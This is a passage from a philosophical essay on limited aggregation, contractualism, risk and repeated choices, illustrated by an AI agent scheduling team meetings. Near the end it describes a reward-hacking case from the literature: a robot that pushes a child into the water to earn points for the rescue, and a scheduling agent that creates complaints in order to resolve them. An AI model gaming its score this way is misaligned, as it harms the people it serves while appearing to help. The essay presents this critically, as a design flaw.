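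To decide what is too far, he asks us to imagine being the person with the weaker claim, with as much concern for ourselves as morality permits. If we could then put our own claim ahead of the strongest competing one, we can sympathize with that person's wish to press it, and the claim counts. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend their own money on preventing it even if the same money would save a stranger's life, but someone about to get a headache may not do the same. So enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

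In this test, Voorhoeve uses the claimants' permission to favour themselves only to decide which claims the agent should count. Unlike the argument about X's life and Y's arm, the test doesn't extend that permission to the agent.

The test is hard to apply to Ana's meeting. Suppose Ben could use a free evening either to make his own week 1 point better or to spare a stranger a loss of 6. Most people would probably let him keep the evening, since people routinely spend money on small comforts that could prevent much larger losses elsewhere. This suggests a threshold below one sixth, in which case the meeting moves. But Ana is not a stranger, and if colleagues owe each other more than strangers do, Ben may not be entitled to put his slightly better week first. Choosing a threshold by Voorhoeve's test therefore requires deciding what team members owe one another, and people may have no precise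 answer. Some who accept the idea of relevance reject the test. According to Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, Victor Tadros denies that people's permissible concern for themselves explains which claims count, and treats the requirements of respect as morally basic.

Some evidence suggests that people share these intuitions. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list. Respondents were asked whether enough cases of paraplegia, or enough headaches, could take priority over saving one young adult's life. Most (63.9%) said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, which fits his principle. Another 31.2% said no to both, and only 4.1% said yes to both, as a total utilitarian would. He warns that people interested in the topic were probably overrepresented.

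Voorhoeve also cites a 1990 case from Oregon. Officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness, and recommended that capping teeth come before treating fatal appendicitis. The proposal caused public outrage. The philosopher Daniel Hausman attributes this to compassion for the people who would be left to die, and Voorhoeve replies that his own principle rests on compassion too. But someone who always sided with the strongest claim would have been just as outraged, so the case is better evidence against adding up every claim than for any particular threshold.

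### Three slots and no winner

Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, objects that Voorhoeve's principle requires people to choose in cycles. Suppose two newcomers, Dana and Eli, join Ana's team, and the agent has three free slots. The morning slot spares Ana a loss of 6, the noon slot spares Dana and Eli a loss of 4 each, and the evening slot gives each of the other nine a gain of 1. With a threshold of one fifth:

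- Noon beats morning by 8 to 6, because a claim of 4 counts against a claim of 6.
- Evening beats noon by 9 to 8, because a claim of 1 counts against a claim of 4.
- Morning beats evening by 6 to 0, because a claim of 1 doesn't count against a claim of 6.

Suppose each change of slot takes an hour of rebooking. An agent that compares slots two at a time could go from morning to noon, from noon to evening and from evening back to morning, losing three hours to end up where it started. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that foresees the whole sequence might refuse the first change, although Wlodek Rabinowicz has argued that even foresight doesn't protect someone with cyclic preferences.

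Voorhoeve would consider all three slots together. Ana's claim is the strongest, so the agent disregards the nine claims of 1 and chooses noon by 8 to 6. If the morning slot were unavailable, the agent would choose evening. He denies that this is inconsistent, because choosing evening when Ana could have had her morning slot is morally different from choosing it when she couldn't. Privitera argues that his solution fails.

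Even if the choices are consistent, it seems odd that the agent has to find out whether the morning slot is free when it isn't going to choose that slot. Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. Suppose you have a spare room but would rather live alone. You could take in an asylum seeker, which would be admirable but isn't required. Then a friend asks to stay, and you owe him the favour. You may turn him away to take in the asylum seeker, but not just to keep your privacy. His request changes what you may do even if you don't grant it, so if you weren't sure whether he had asked, you would have reason to look for his email.

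The analogy shows that an option nobody chooses can matter. But a supervising agent may get its list of options from the people whose interests it is weighing. For example, Dana would rather meet at noon than in the evening, and she can get the agent to choose noon by pointing out that the morning is free.

### Comparing options in pairs

Mann thinks Voorhoeve is wrong to decide once, for the whole list of options, whether a claim counts. Suppose noon suits three people with 4 at stake each, and evening suits two others with 4 each and the nine with 1 each. Evening beats morning by 8 to 6 even without the nine, and it beats noon by 17 to 12 with them. But if Ana's claim removes the nine from the whole comparison, noon wins with 12, against 8 for evening and 6 for morning. Ana doesn't seem to gain from this, since she doesn't get her slot either way.

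It is also unclear how strong a person's claim is when they could end up at any of several levels. Take the original large-cost meeting and add a Sunday slot that would leave all ten people at 1. If we measure a claim from the person's worst option, each colleague's claim to the late slot is 11 − 1 = 10, up from 1. The late slot now satisfies claims totalling 93, and the present time satisfies claims totalling 90. All of them count, so adding a slot that nobody wants has turned the principle into plain addition, and the meeting moves. Mann's own example uses an option in which over a million people die, and she finds counterexamples to two other ways of measuring claims across a whole list of options.

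She proposes that a claim can count against only one alternative at a time. Each comparison then involves two options, so each person has two levels of wellbeing and the strength of a claim is clear. In the Sunday slot example, the present time beats both alternatives, so the meeting stays at that time.

Mann's rule selects an option that is unbeaten in these comparisons. If there is a cycle, it selects the option whose worst defeat is least bad. In the original three-slot example, morning loses to noon with 6 points in its favour, and noon loses to evening with 8. Evening loses to morning with none, because none of the nine claims counts against Ana's. The rule selects noon because it has the most points in its favour when it loses. Mann compares this to three boxers who have each won one fight and lost one, where losing by a knockout is worse than losing on points.

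This gives the agent a definite answer whenever the slots form a cycle, and it deals with the Sunday slot. But in this cycle Mann and Voorhoeve both choose noon, so Dana still benefits from adding the morning slot to the list.

### Colleagues with different stakes on the same side

People who prefer the same slot rarely have the same amount at stake. Voorhoeve stated his principle only for cases where the claims on each side either all count or are all set aside. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) shows that when a side has both kinds of claim, it is unclear what "the strongest competing claim" means.

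A small claim could be set aside when it is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the opposite side. Suppose the morning slot suits Ana, who has 6 at stake, and the evening slot suits Dana and Eli, who have 4 each. Evening wins by 8 to 6. Now three people with 1 at stake ask for the morning, and a thousand people with 1 at stake ask for the evening. The three new morning claims count because 1 is large enough compared with 4, the strongest evening claim. The thousand new evening claims don't count because 1 is too small compared with Ana's 6. Morning now wins by 9 to 8, even though evening gained far more support. Tomlin objects that claims of equal strength should have equal weight in the decision.

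The agent could instead compare every claim with the strongest one on either side, so that claims of the same strength all count or all drop out. Suppose nine people with 1 at stake each want the morning, while Dana and Eli, with 8 at stake between them, want the evening. Morning wins by 9 to 8. If Ana, who has 6 at stake, then turns out to want the morning too, the nine smaller claims are too weak beside hers to count, and evening wins by 8 to 6. Morning loses because someone with a lot at stake joined its supporters. Tomlin gives the example of a lifeboat crew on its way to a hundred people with mild impairments. When the crew learns that another person in the group is dying, its ethics adviser tells it to turn around.

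The principles that equal claims get the same weight and that an extra supporter can't harm a side both seem very plausible. Tomlin tried two more complicated ways of setting the bar, found that each violated at least one of them, and suspects that no version can satisfy both. He had been ready to accept this form of limited aggregation until he found these cases.

Mann defends the reading that looks only at the opposite side. This fits her view that a claim counts against some alternatives and not others. The three morning supporters are up against Dana and Eli, while the thousand evening supporters are up against Ana, which gives a reason to treat the two groups differently. The reason is intelligible, but it's still not much easier to accept that evening loses after gaining a thousand supporters to morning's three. *The Relevance View* (Mann, 2026) describes a doctoral thesis that combines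 a reply to Tomlin with her method for longer lists of options. The thesis also answers the objection that our intuitions about vast numbers are unreliable, and it extends the idea of relevance to choices that affect which people will exist.

### Local relevance and Horton's dilemma

Both readings that Tomlin considered are forms of *global relevance*, because one comparison decides whether a claim counts in the choice as a whole. Under *local relevance*, a claim can be too weak to count against Ana's and still count against Dana's. The agent matches opposing claims with each other, and once the strongest have been matched, weaker claims can still affect the result. When Ana joins the nine morning supporters, Dana and Eli's 8 points outweigh her 6 by 2. The nine claims of 1 count against those 2 points, so the morning still wins.

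A purely local view can let something trivial settle a serious choice. In Frances Kamm's example, we can either save one person's life or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. The two lives balance, so the sore throat would settle the choice. Kamm thinks it shouldn't, and Hart agrees. But Hart also thinks that if a hundred people would each lose a hand, their claims should break a tie between two lives, even if no number of hands could outweigh a life. He concludes that there are two kinds of relevance, since a claim may be too weak to outweigh another but strong enough to break a tie. An agent that follows Hart needs a second, lower threshold for ties.

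Joe Horton argued in "Always Aggregate" (2018) that limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates it with cases that are easy to adapt to a scheduling problem. Suppose a company holds one call for all staff, in the morning or the evening. Ana has 6 at stake and wants the morning, while a hundred people with 1 at stake each want the evening. Under limited aggregation, the claims of 1 don't count against Ana's, so the call is in the morning. Then fourteen people join the company.

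| | Want the morning | Want the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the company | Ana, with 6 at stake | 100 people, with 1 each |
| Joining | 10 people, with 4 each | 4 people, with 2 each |

The morning has gained more supporters than the evening, and they have more at stake, so the call should surely stay in the morning. But suppose the agent deals with the strongest claim first and weighs Ana's 6 against the four newcomers who want the evening. Their total of 8 outweighs hers. The agent then weighs the hundred people with 1 at stake each against the ten with 4 each. Stakes of 1 do count against stakes of 4, so the hundred win by 100 to 40 and the call moves to the evening. On this first horn of the dilemma, a side can lose because it gained the stronger support.

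An agent that keeps the call in the morning faces the second horn of the dilemma. Suppose the company had originally held two separate calls. Ana and the four people with 2 at stake were on one, and evening won 8 to 6. The ten people with 4 at stake and the hundred with 1 were on the other, and evening won 100 to 40. When the company merges the calls, the agent chooses the morning, even though evening won both separate decisions and nobody's stake has changed.

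Hart agrees that no acceptable view can make a side lose because its support grew stronger, but he thinks we can avoid this by matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The four claims of 2 then face the claims of 4, which easily outweigh them. The claims of 1 don't count against Ana's 6, so nothing is left to outweigh it and the call stays in the morning. Hart also argues that this matching is more respectful, since it is better to tell people you can't help them because you are helping others with similar losses than because you are helping others with much less at stake.

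No version of limited aggregation can avoid the reversal when the calls merge. To show this, Hart divides the same people differently. If Ana had shared a call with the hundred, and the ten had shared a call with the four, morning would have won in both calls. Whichever time the agent picks for the merged call, it contradicts the results of either the original division or this one.

Hart thinks this is acceptable, because the value of a combination often differs from what its parts would suggest. One bookend is worth more if you have the other, and a football team with the better player in every position can lose to a team that plays well together. Merging the calls changes whom each person competes with and combines different kinds of strength, since the morning side gains people with larger stakes and the evening side gains more people. When the fourteen newcomers join, by contrast, the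 morning side gains both more people and larger stakes, so switching away from the morning would be unjustified.

Horton objected that such reversals make moral decisions depend on trivial facts. Suppose there are two pairs of buttons, each button saves a different group, and you may press one button from each pair. If you can reach only one pair at a time, you decide about each separately. With slightly longer arms, you could press two buttons together, and you might save different people. Hart replies that arm length is irrelevant. If the choice in one pair doesn't restrict the choice in the other, they are separate decisions even if you make them at the same moment. By this reasoning, an agent that processes a hundred independent requests overnight should decide each as if it were the only one. It should consider requests together only when granting one limits what it can do about another.

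This is a good answer to the buttons, but Hart's defence of the merged call will mostly persuade people who already believe that large claims can stop small ones from counting. A utilitarian can accept that every version of limited aggregation has this problem and take it as a reason to add up every claim, as Horton does.

### A veto for the person with most to lose

In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer bases his view on what the agent could say to the people it doesn't help. He argues that a respectful explanation can't appeal to claims that are trivial next to theirs. His view, Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, combines local matching with a global veto. The agent starts with the strongest claims, because the people with the most to lose most need a justification. It can match a claim only with others that are relevant to it. Anyone with a strong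 claim can also veto a kind of claim that is too weak to count against their own, if counting it would stop them from getting what they need.

Suppose the morning slot suits Ana, who has 6 at stake, and Ben, who has 4. The evening slot suits Dana and Eli, who have 4 each, and five people who have 1 each. If every claim counts, evening wins by 13 to 10. Ana would then lose her slot because of five people whose claims are trivial next to hers, so she can veto those claims, and morning wins by 10 to 8.

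Suppose Ana's only allies are three people with 1 at stake, and Dana and Eli again want the evening. Counting the three helps Ana, so she has no reason to veto them. The three people's claims are strong enough to count against Dana's and Eli's, so morning wins by 9 to 8. Steuwer can also avoid the lifeboat problem this way, because when Ana joins a group of people with smaller stakes, her claim no longer removes theirs from the decision. If a thousand people with 1 at stake also want the evening, evening wins whether or not Ana uses her veto, because Dana and Eli outweigh her on their own.

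An agent that follows Steuwer would therefore count a claim of a given size when it helps the person with most at stake, but not when it would defeat that person's claim. He defends this asymmetry by pointing out that someone would have grounds to complain of disrespect only in the second case. Within a single decision, claims of the same size either all count or all drop out, so the view meets Tomlin's demand for equal weight.

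The veto produces a new reversal, though. When Ana and her three allies face Dana and Eli, morning wins by 9 to 8. If one more person with 6 at stake then joins each side, the newcomer on the evening side can veto the three claims of 1, because they would deprive her of her slot, and evening wins by 14 to 12. Steuwer accepts this kind of result because the agent would now owe someone on the evening side a better explanation.

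But suppose the newcomer on the morning side has 7 at stake and the one on the evening side still has 6. Evening still wins, by 14 to 13. Morning has gained the stronger of the two new claims and lost as a result, which is very close to what Hart considers devastating. Hart says Steuwer's view falls on a version of the first horn, and this example seems to support him. Hart and Steuwer disagree about what respect requires, so a designer can't settle how to match claims just by telling the agent to respect everyone.

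### What a working agent would need

A designer using limited aggregation has to choose a threshold, and the agent will be sensitive to small errors near it. Suppose gains count only if they are at least one fifth of Ana's loss. If her true loss is 4.8, her nine colleagues' gains of 1 each count. But if the agent estimates her loss at 5.2, the minimum rises to 1.04 and all nine gains are excluded. The error of 0.4 removes 9 points from one side, whereas it would change a plain sum by only 0.4. A weight that declines gradually, as in Walen's proposal, would make the agent less sensitive to such errors, but the designer would have to choose how it declines.

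The distribution of gains can also matter. Suppose Ana loses 6 again, but five of her colleagues gain 1.3 each and the other four gain 0.625. The total gain is still 9. With a bar of 1.2, only the five larger gains count, but they add up to 6.5, which outweighs Ana's loss, so the meeting moves. When each colleague gained exactly 1, it stayed where it was. The principle requires this difference because it concerns the strength of individual claims. An agent therefore can't work with the team's average gain and has to estimate each person's stake well enough to tell 1.1 from 1.3.

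Matching claims is also harder with real data. Steuwer and Hart both assume exact exchange rates, such as ten moderate impairments for one severe one, so that groups of claims match without a remainder. Stakes of 7 and 4 don't match evenly, so an agent would need a rule for any leftover part of a claim. The order of matching also affects the result, as the company call showed. Of the methods considered here, Hart's avoids the worst reversals, but it requires a measure of closeness.

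For more than two options, Mann's pairwise rule looks like the best available starting point, because under it an unwanted option doesn't inflate everyone's claims. Combining it with Hart's matching method would take further work, since Mann compares each claim with the strongest one on the opposite side.

Tomlin raises a further problem about resources that the agent can divide. A hospital with a million dollars could save two lives at $500,000 each or give a billion people a headache pill at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could treat any two of these patients, so by Voorhoeve's definition no two claims compete, even though the case looks like a choice between two groups. Most decisions about hours, budgets and staff have this structure.

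Suppose a supervising agent has nine hours of cover to hand out. One hour would spare Ana a loss of 6, eight hours would spare Dana a loss of 4, and one hour each would give eight colleagues a gain of 1 apiece. Suppose also that a stake of 1 is too small to count against a stake of 6 but large enough to count against a stake of 4. If the agent ignores every stake that is too small to count against Ana's, it gives one hour to Ana and eight to Dana. But Ana gets her hour either way, so she has no complaint if the other eight hours go to the colleagues, whose combined gain of 8 outweighs Dana's loss of 4.

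The agent could fix this by starting with the strongest claim and, once that is met, comparing the remaining people only with each other. But if Ana's cover took all nine hours and several medium-sized claims together outweighed hers, the agent would help those people instead and might have an hour or two left over. Tomlin leaves open whether it could then use this time for the smallest claims or would wrong Ana by doing so.

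## What changes when costs are uncertain or repeated?

In the large-cost version of the meeting, everyone knows in advance that Ana will lose. Suppose instead that the ten members of the team live in ten different time zones, and that the agent has ten new slots to choose from. Each slot falls at three in the morning for one person, who drops from 10 to 4, and it lifts the other nine to 11. The agent draws a slot at random. Everyone then has a one-in-ten chance of losing 6 and a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 1, an expected gain of

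$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 6 = 0.3.$$

All ten people gain from the draw if we judge it *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, but one of them loses 6, as Ana did, if we judge it *ex post*, by how each person ends up.

A total utilitarian approves of the draw both before and after it happens, because the total is 103 whoever is drawn. Under other rules, the verdict depends on whether the agent judges the draw by expected levels (ex ante) or by final levels (ex post). Under maximin, the draw is better ex ante, because everyone's expected level is 10.3 instead of 10, but worse ex post, because somebody ends up at 4. The Nash product gives the same two verdicts. The logarithms of the ten levels add up to 23.03 if the meeting stays, compared with 23.32 for the expected levels under the draw and 22.97 for the final levels.

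These figures assume that a prospect is as good for someone as its expected wellbeing. People with logarithmic risk aversion would consider the draw no better than a guaranteed wellbeing of 9.94, so for them it isn't a gain even before the outcome is known.

### Is a fair draw better than picking Ana?

The agent could also skip the draw and give Ana the night slot. Under an impartial ranking, it doesn't matter which person is at 4, so all ten possible results are equally good. By the independence axiom behind Harsanyi's theorem, a gamble among equally good results is exactly as good as any one of them. So the draw is no better than picking Ana, and the sum is 103 either way. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that such a draw is better because it gives everyone a fair chance. He concluded that the axiom may hold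 for one person's choices but not for a society's.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that giving artificial lotteries a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. One difficulty is that after the draw has picked Ana, a second draw would again give everyone an equal chance. An agent that valued equal chances and ignored the past would therefore have as much reason to redraw as it had to draw the first time.

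Another reply keeps the axiom and describes the results in more detail. "Ana's wellbeing is 4 after a fair draw" and "Ana's wellbeing is 4 because the agent picked her" are different results, so the agent can rank one above the other. But it has to record how it made each decision as well as each person's resulting wellbeing. A total utilitarian can use this reply only if unfair treatment lowers someone's wellbeing, for example because Ana resents it.

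### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualists, who compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, disagree about how to measure a complaint when nobody knows who will be harmed. On the ex ante view, we discount each person's complaint by how unlikely they are to be harmed. On the ex post view, we consider the full complaint of whoever will end up worst off, even if we can't yet name them. Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), and Rüger criticises it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018).

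In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

- The *paralysing* vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The *risky* vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.
- The *selective* vaccine fully cures 999,000 children and fails for 1,000 others, whose names we know.

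About a thousand children will die if we choose the risky vaccine, so the ex post view prefers the paralysing one. Frick thinks this overlooks an important difference between the risky and the selective vaccine. Suppose there were only one child, and full health were worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8 and the risky one an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about her would choose the risky one. The same is true of each of the million children. We could therefore justify the risky vaccine to every child, including those who later die of the virus, because it was in their best interest when we chose it. We couldn't justify the selective vaccine to the thousand named children in this way. Similarly, the agent could tell whoever draws the night slot that the draw was in their interest, but it couldn't tell Ana that if it had simply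 picked her.

The ex post view also seems to forbid too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses people who live under flight paths and never fly. If debris from aircraft has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each of ten million such people, about ten of them will be hit. A severe injury is worse than any passenger's loss of convenience, so the ex post view seems to ban air travel. Elizabeth Ashford objected that a life without such remote risks to others would be extremely burdensome. Endörfer answers that the ex post view applies only to foreseeable harms, which he defines as those where each of $n$ people has roughly a $1/n$ chance of being the victim. (He treats this as near certainty that someone will be harmed, but if the risks are independent, the chance is only about 63%.)

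### Ignorance as an excuse

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view lets mere ignorance change what is right. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25. Their thicker glass stops the bullets, but the splinters disfigure the hostages and lower each one's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will say you should spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected wellbeing is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box so that 25 people avoid a fairly minor harm.

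A scheduling agent could easily know that the late slot falls at three in the morning for one team member but not know which one, because it hasn't opened the file that shows where everyone lives. On its evidence, each person's expected gain is 0.3, so it may move the meeting. If it opens the file and learns that the member is Ana, it has to leave the meeting where it is.

Frick thinks we may use a vaccine even if we could identify its victims only with a very expensive test, because there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to find out more. Opening a file takes almost no effort, so Frick could reject the agent's excuse. But if someone has deleted the file, Frick has to allow the move, and Rüger would say that nothing important has changed for Ana.

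*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of risk estimated from the available evidence. A random draw that hasn't happened yet might then weaken a complaint, but ignorance of a settled fact wouldn't. This fits the scheduling case well, though Rüger doubts that objective chances exist.

Frick's view also favours people we can identify. In one of his cases, a mine's owners can either rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on safety, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future workers. The safety measures would save two lives on average, but no worker has a claim to more than a two-percentage-point reduction in risk, so Frick favours the rescue. With a thousand workers, the safety measures would save twenty lives on average. Frick concedes that his view goes too far there and must be combined with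 other principles about people's wellbeing in general. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist can use the same principles. Those principles also wouldn't help with the glass boxes, because a utilitarian would let the hostage die too.

Endörfer objects that the ex ante view can't explain why we should compensate victims in full. If a one-in-ten chance of losing 6 points counts as a complaint of 0.6, it is hard to see why the agent should make up more than 0.6 to the person who loses 6. His objection concerns cases where the people at risk get no benefit, so it is weaker when the whole team enters the draw. Compensation can make the ex post view less strict. If a day off makes up for 5 of the 6 points, the loser has a remaining complaint of 1, which is no larger than each colleague's gain.

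### Taking turns

Most scheduling decisions recur. Suppose the team meets weekly for ten weeks, and the agent can either use Ana's night slot every time or give each person one turn at night. If they take turns, each person loses 6 points once and gains 1 point nine times, for a net gain of 3. If the agent always uses Ana's night slot, she loses 60 points and each colleague gains 10. The team gains 30 points in both cases, so comparing totals gives the agent no reason to prefer taking turns.

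The table gives the total of each person's weekly levels over the ten weeks, and the results when the agent adds up the logarithms of either the weekly levels or those totals.

| Over ten weeks | Meeting stays | Ana always has the night slot | Everyone takes a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's total | 100 | 40 | 103 |
| Each colleague's total | 100 | 110 | 103 |
| Sum of all totals | 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,030 |
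| Logarithms, week by week | 230.26 | 229.67 | 229.67 |
| Logarithms of the totals | 46.05 | 45.99 | 46.35 |

An agent that adds up the logarithms of wellbeing one week at a time never moves the meeting, even though taking turns would leave all ten people better off over ten weeks. It also ranks taking turns equal to always picking Ana, because in both cases every week has one person at 4 and nine at 11. If it applies the same rule to the ten-week totals, it ranks taking turns first and always picking Ana last. The result of limited aggregation also depends on the period. With a relevance threshold of one fifth, the colleagues' gains of 1 don't count against a loss of 6 in a single week. Over ten weeks of taking turns, nobody loses, so the agent has no competing claims to weigh.

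Using each person's total over time assumes that their good weeks make up for a bad one. This respects the separateness of persons, because whoever bears the cost also gets the benefit. It seems fair for lost sleep, but it wouldn't be for a serious injury.

The length of the record also affects the decision. Suppose that each week the agent adds the logarithms of everyone's total points so far and picks the option with the higher sum. In the first week, it leaves the meeting alone. In the second, everyone starts with 10 points, so leaving the meeting alone would put all ten people at 20, while moving it would put one person at 14 and nine at 21. The agent now moves the meeting, because the sum is 30.04 if it does and 29.96 if it doesn't, though that week's gains and losses are the same as before. As the record grows, a single bad week counts for less, so the designer has to decide how far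 back the record should go.

A separate draw each week also gives everyone an expected gain of 3, but the ten draws will almost never pick ten different people. Each person has a 35% chance of getting no night slots and a 26% chance of getting two or more, which would leave them at least 4 points behind. The agent can do better by drawing the order at random once and keeping to it. Each person then takes exactly one night slot and is sure to gain 3, provided the arrangement lasts all ten weeks. If the project ends after three weeks, three people are 4 points behind and the other seven are 3 ahead.

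### What a utilitarian can say for taking turns

A total utilitarian can still favour taking turns if doing so has effects that the table leaves out. Ana's tenth bad night may harm her more than her first. If each one lowers her wellbeing by 0.25 more than the last, she loses 71.25 in total, and always picking her gains the team 18.75 instead of 30. She may also come to resent her colleagues, work less well with them, or quit.

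Even an agent that considers one decision at a time can take the later effects of each one into account. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, gives the example of someone who works through a friend's birthday instead of meeting for coffee. If the friend will resent this and stop meeting them, the resentment and the lost meetings are both reasons not to work that afternoon.

But indirect effects can also favour picking Ana every time. If she gets used to the hour and each night lowers her wellbeing by 0.25 points less than the last, always picking her gains the team 41.25 points. Always picking her is also better if she copes slightly better than the others. For example, if a night slot lowers her wellbeing by 5.9 points and anyone else's by 6, always picking her gains the team 31 points, against 30.1 for taking turns. A total utilitarian will then give her every night slot, unless resentment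 and similar effects reduce the gain from always picking her by at least 0.9 points.

### Tiny risks, taken many times

Repetition causes a different problem for limited aggregation. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that the view fails when an agent makes many risky choices. Wu also gives a version of this argument.

1. You can cure someone's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-zillion chance that another person dies. You should snap. We run such risks when we drive to the shop to buy somebody aspirin.
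2. You can cure a zillion headaches by snapping your fingers, but one random member of another group will die. According to limited aggregation, you must not snap.
3. You walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each one cures a headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket, and whoever holds it dies.

Pressing any one button is like snapping in the first case, so you should press it. But pressing them all cures a zillion headaches and results in one death, a trade you must not make in the second case. Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013) made a similar argument about repeatedly exposing people to a tiny risk of death to cure their headaches. Horton again takes the problem as a reason to add up every claim.

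A supervising agent could be in the same position. Suppose it handles a million requests a year, and each one spares somebody a headache at a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident to somebody else. If it approves each request on its merits, the company should expect about one death a year. *Risks and Weak Aggregation* distinguishes policymakers who affirm that individual choices are permissible from those who regulate to address problems that arise from many choices. Only the second kind should treat the policy as their own act and assess its risks accordingly. Whoever decides how the agent handles all million requests seems closer to the second kind.

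### Choosing day by day or all at once

Wu replies that the same conflict arises when every outcome is certain, so risk isn't the source of the problem. Suppose that, under limited aggregation, a rescuer should save twenty arms rather than one life, and twenty fingers rather than one arm, but one life rather than any number of fingers. The rescuer knows in advance that there will be three choices, each between different people.

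| | Saves | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Each choice follows the rule, but over the three days the rescuer gives up twice as many lives, arms and fingers as they save. If they had to choose between the two groups at once, they would save the group they gave up.

Both arguments rely on three principles about choice over time. First, a choice within a series has the same moral status as an identical choice made on its own. Second, if every choice in a series is right, the series is right. Third, if a series is right, it is right to choose its outcome directly over the outcome of the alternative series.

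Wu argues that versions of these principles also fail in other cases. Suppose you have no preference between coffee and tea, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't make you prefer it. On Monday you may choose plain tea over coffee with a dollar, and on Tuesday plain coffee over tea with a dollar. You then have one tea and one coffee, when you could have had both drinks and two dollars.

Another of Wu's examples concerns self-sacrifice. It seems that you must endure one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but that nobody has to endure decades of pain to spare any number of people an hour each. Enough single seconds add up to decades. (Wu uses 20,000 seconds, which is only five and a half hours. It takes about 1.7 billion to make 55 years, but the argument works just as well with that number.)

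Wu argues that the principles mix two ways of choosing. On the *Immediate Perspective*, you consider only what the present choice affects, including your later options. On the *Planning Perspective*, you compare the outcomes of whole series of choices and pick the best series. The rescuer ends up saving the smaller group on the first perspective and the larger group on the second. Wu thinks defenders of limited aggregation can adopt either perspective, but not both at once.

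Horton objects to both the Immediate Perspective and the Planning Perspective. Suppose that on Monday the rescuer could also save either whole group immediately. The Immediate Perspective would then favour saving the larger group, though it leads to saving the smaller one if the choices come one at a time. Against the Planning Perspective, Horton imagines that the rescuer has a weak heart and may die after Monday. What the rescuer should do on Monday would then depend on their health, even though their health makes no difference to the people they can save that day. Wu replies that each objection assumes the other perspective.

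This shows that limited aggregation can be consistent, but both problems remain for an agent. If the agent decides request by request, people may get a different result by submitting their requests together. If it plans ahead, its decision today can depend on whether the company will still be using it next month. Simply adding up everyone's wellbeing avoids both problems when the choices don't affect one another, because the best choice each day is also part of the best series.

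Wu suggests that the right perspective may depend on whom the choices affect. The rescuer's choices affect each person only once, so the separateness of persons may be a reason to consider each day by itself. Planning makes more sense when choices affect the same people repeatedly. Weekly meetings with a fixed team do, which supports keeping running totals for Ana and her colleagues. But if the agent considers each of its million requests by itself, it still approves them all, and somebody will probably die so that others can avoid headaches.

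### Pushing a child into the water

Planning over a whole series can also go wrong if the agent adds up the wrong quantity. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that gets a score for each state it brings about. A child in the water scores −0.2, a rescued child scores 0.5, and a child left safely on the shore scores 0. If the robot adds up these scores and is sure it can rescue the child, its best option is to push the child in and then rescue them. This adds 0.3 to its total each time, or 3 over ten repetitions.

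Yun and colleagues want to score a series so that a second push and rescue makes it worse. They test three formulas on a case in which a robot starts with the child already in the water.

| | Rescue only | Rescue, push in, rescue again |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Blame for bad states after the start | 0 | −0.1 |
| Blame, reduced for repeated states | 0 | −0.05 |

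If it uses the average, the robot gains nothing by repeating the cycle but has no reason to avoid it. Both blame formulas penalise the second push, but they don't count good states, so a rescue scores 0, the same as the starting state with the child still in the water. None of the three formulas has all the properties that Yun and colleagues think a good one should have.

The example shows a problem with the robot's scoring more than with total utilitarianism. A rescued child is no better off than one who never fell in, so a sum of the child's own wellbeing would give the robot no reason to push. The robot earns the 0.5 for rescuing the child from a danger it created. A scheduling agent would have the same incentive if it earned points for every complaint it resolved. It could move Ana's meeting to three in the morning, wait for her to object, and earn 6 points by moving it back, although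 a record of her weekly wellbeing would show only a loss of 6.

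## What goes wrong when the agent counts teams instead of people?

To keep a record of Ana's weeks, the agent needs figures for each person. Many companies store only one figure per team, such as the average answer to a satisfaction survey. An agent that uses team figures can go wrong even if adding up wellbeing is the right method.

### Averages of averages

Suppose the agent can either raise the wellbeing of each member of a two-person team by 2 points or raise that of each member of an eight-person team by 1. Helping the large team adds 8 points in total and helping the small one adds 4, so a total utilitarian helps the large team. But if the agent averages within each team and then across the two teams, helping the small team raises the result by 1 and helping the large team raises it by 0.5.

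With $K$ teams, where team $k$ has $n_k$ members, the average of the team averages is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} W_i,$$

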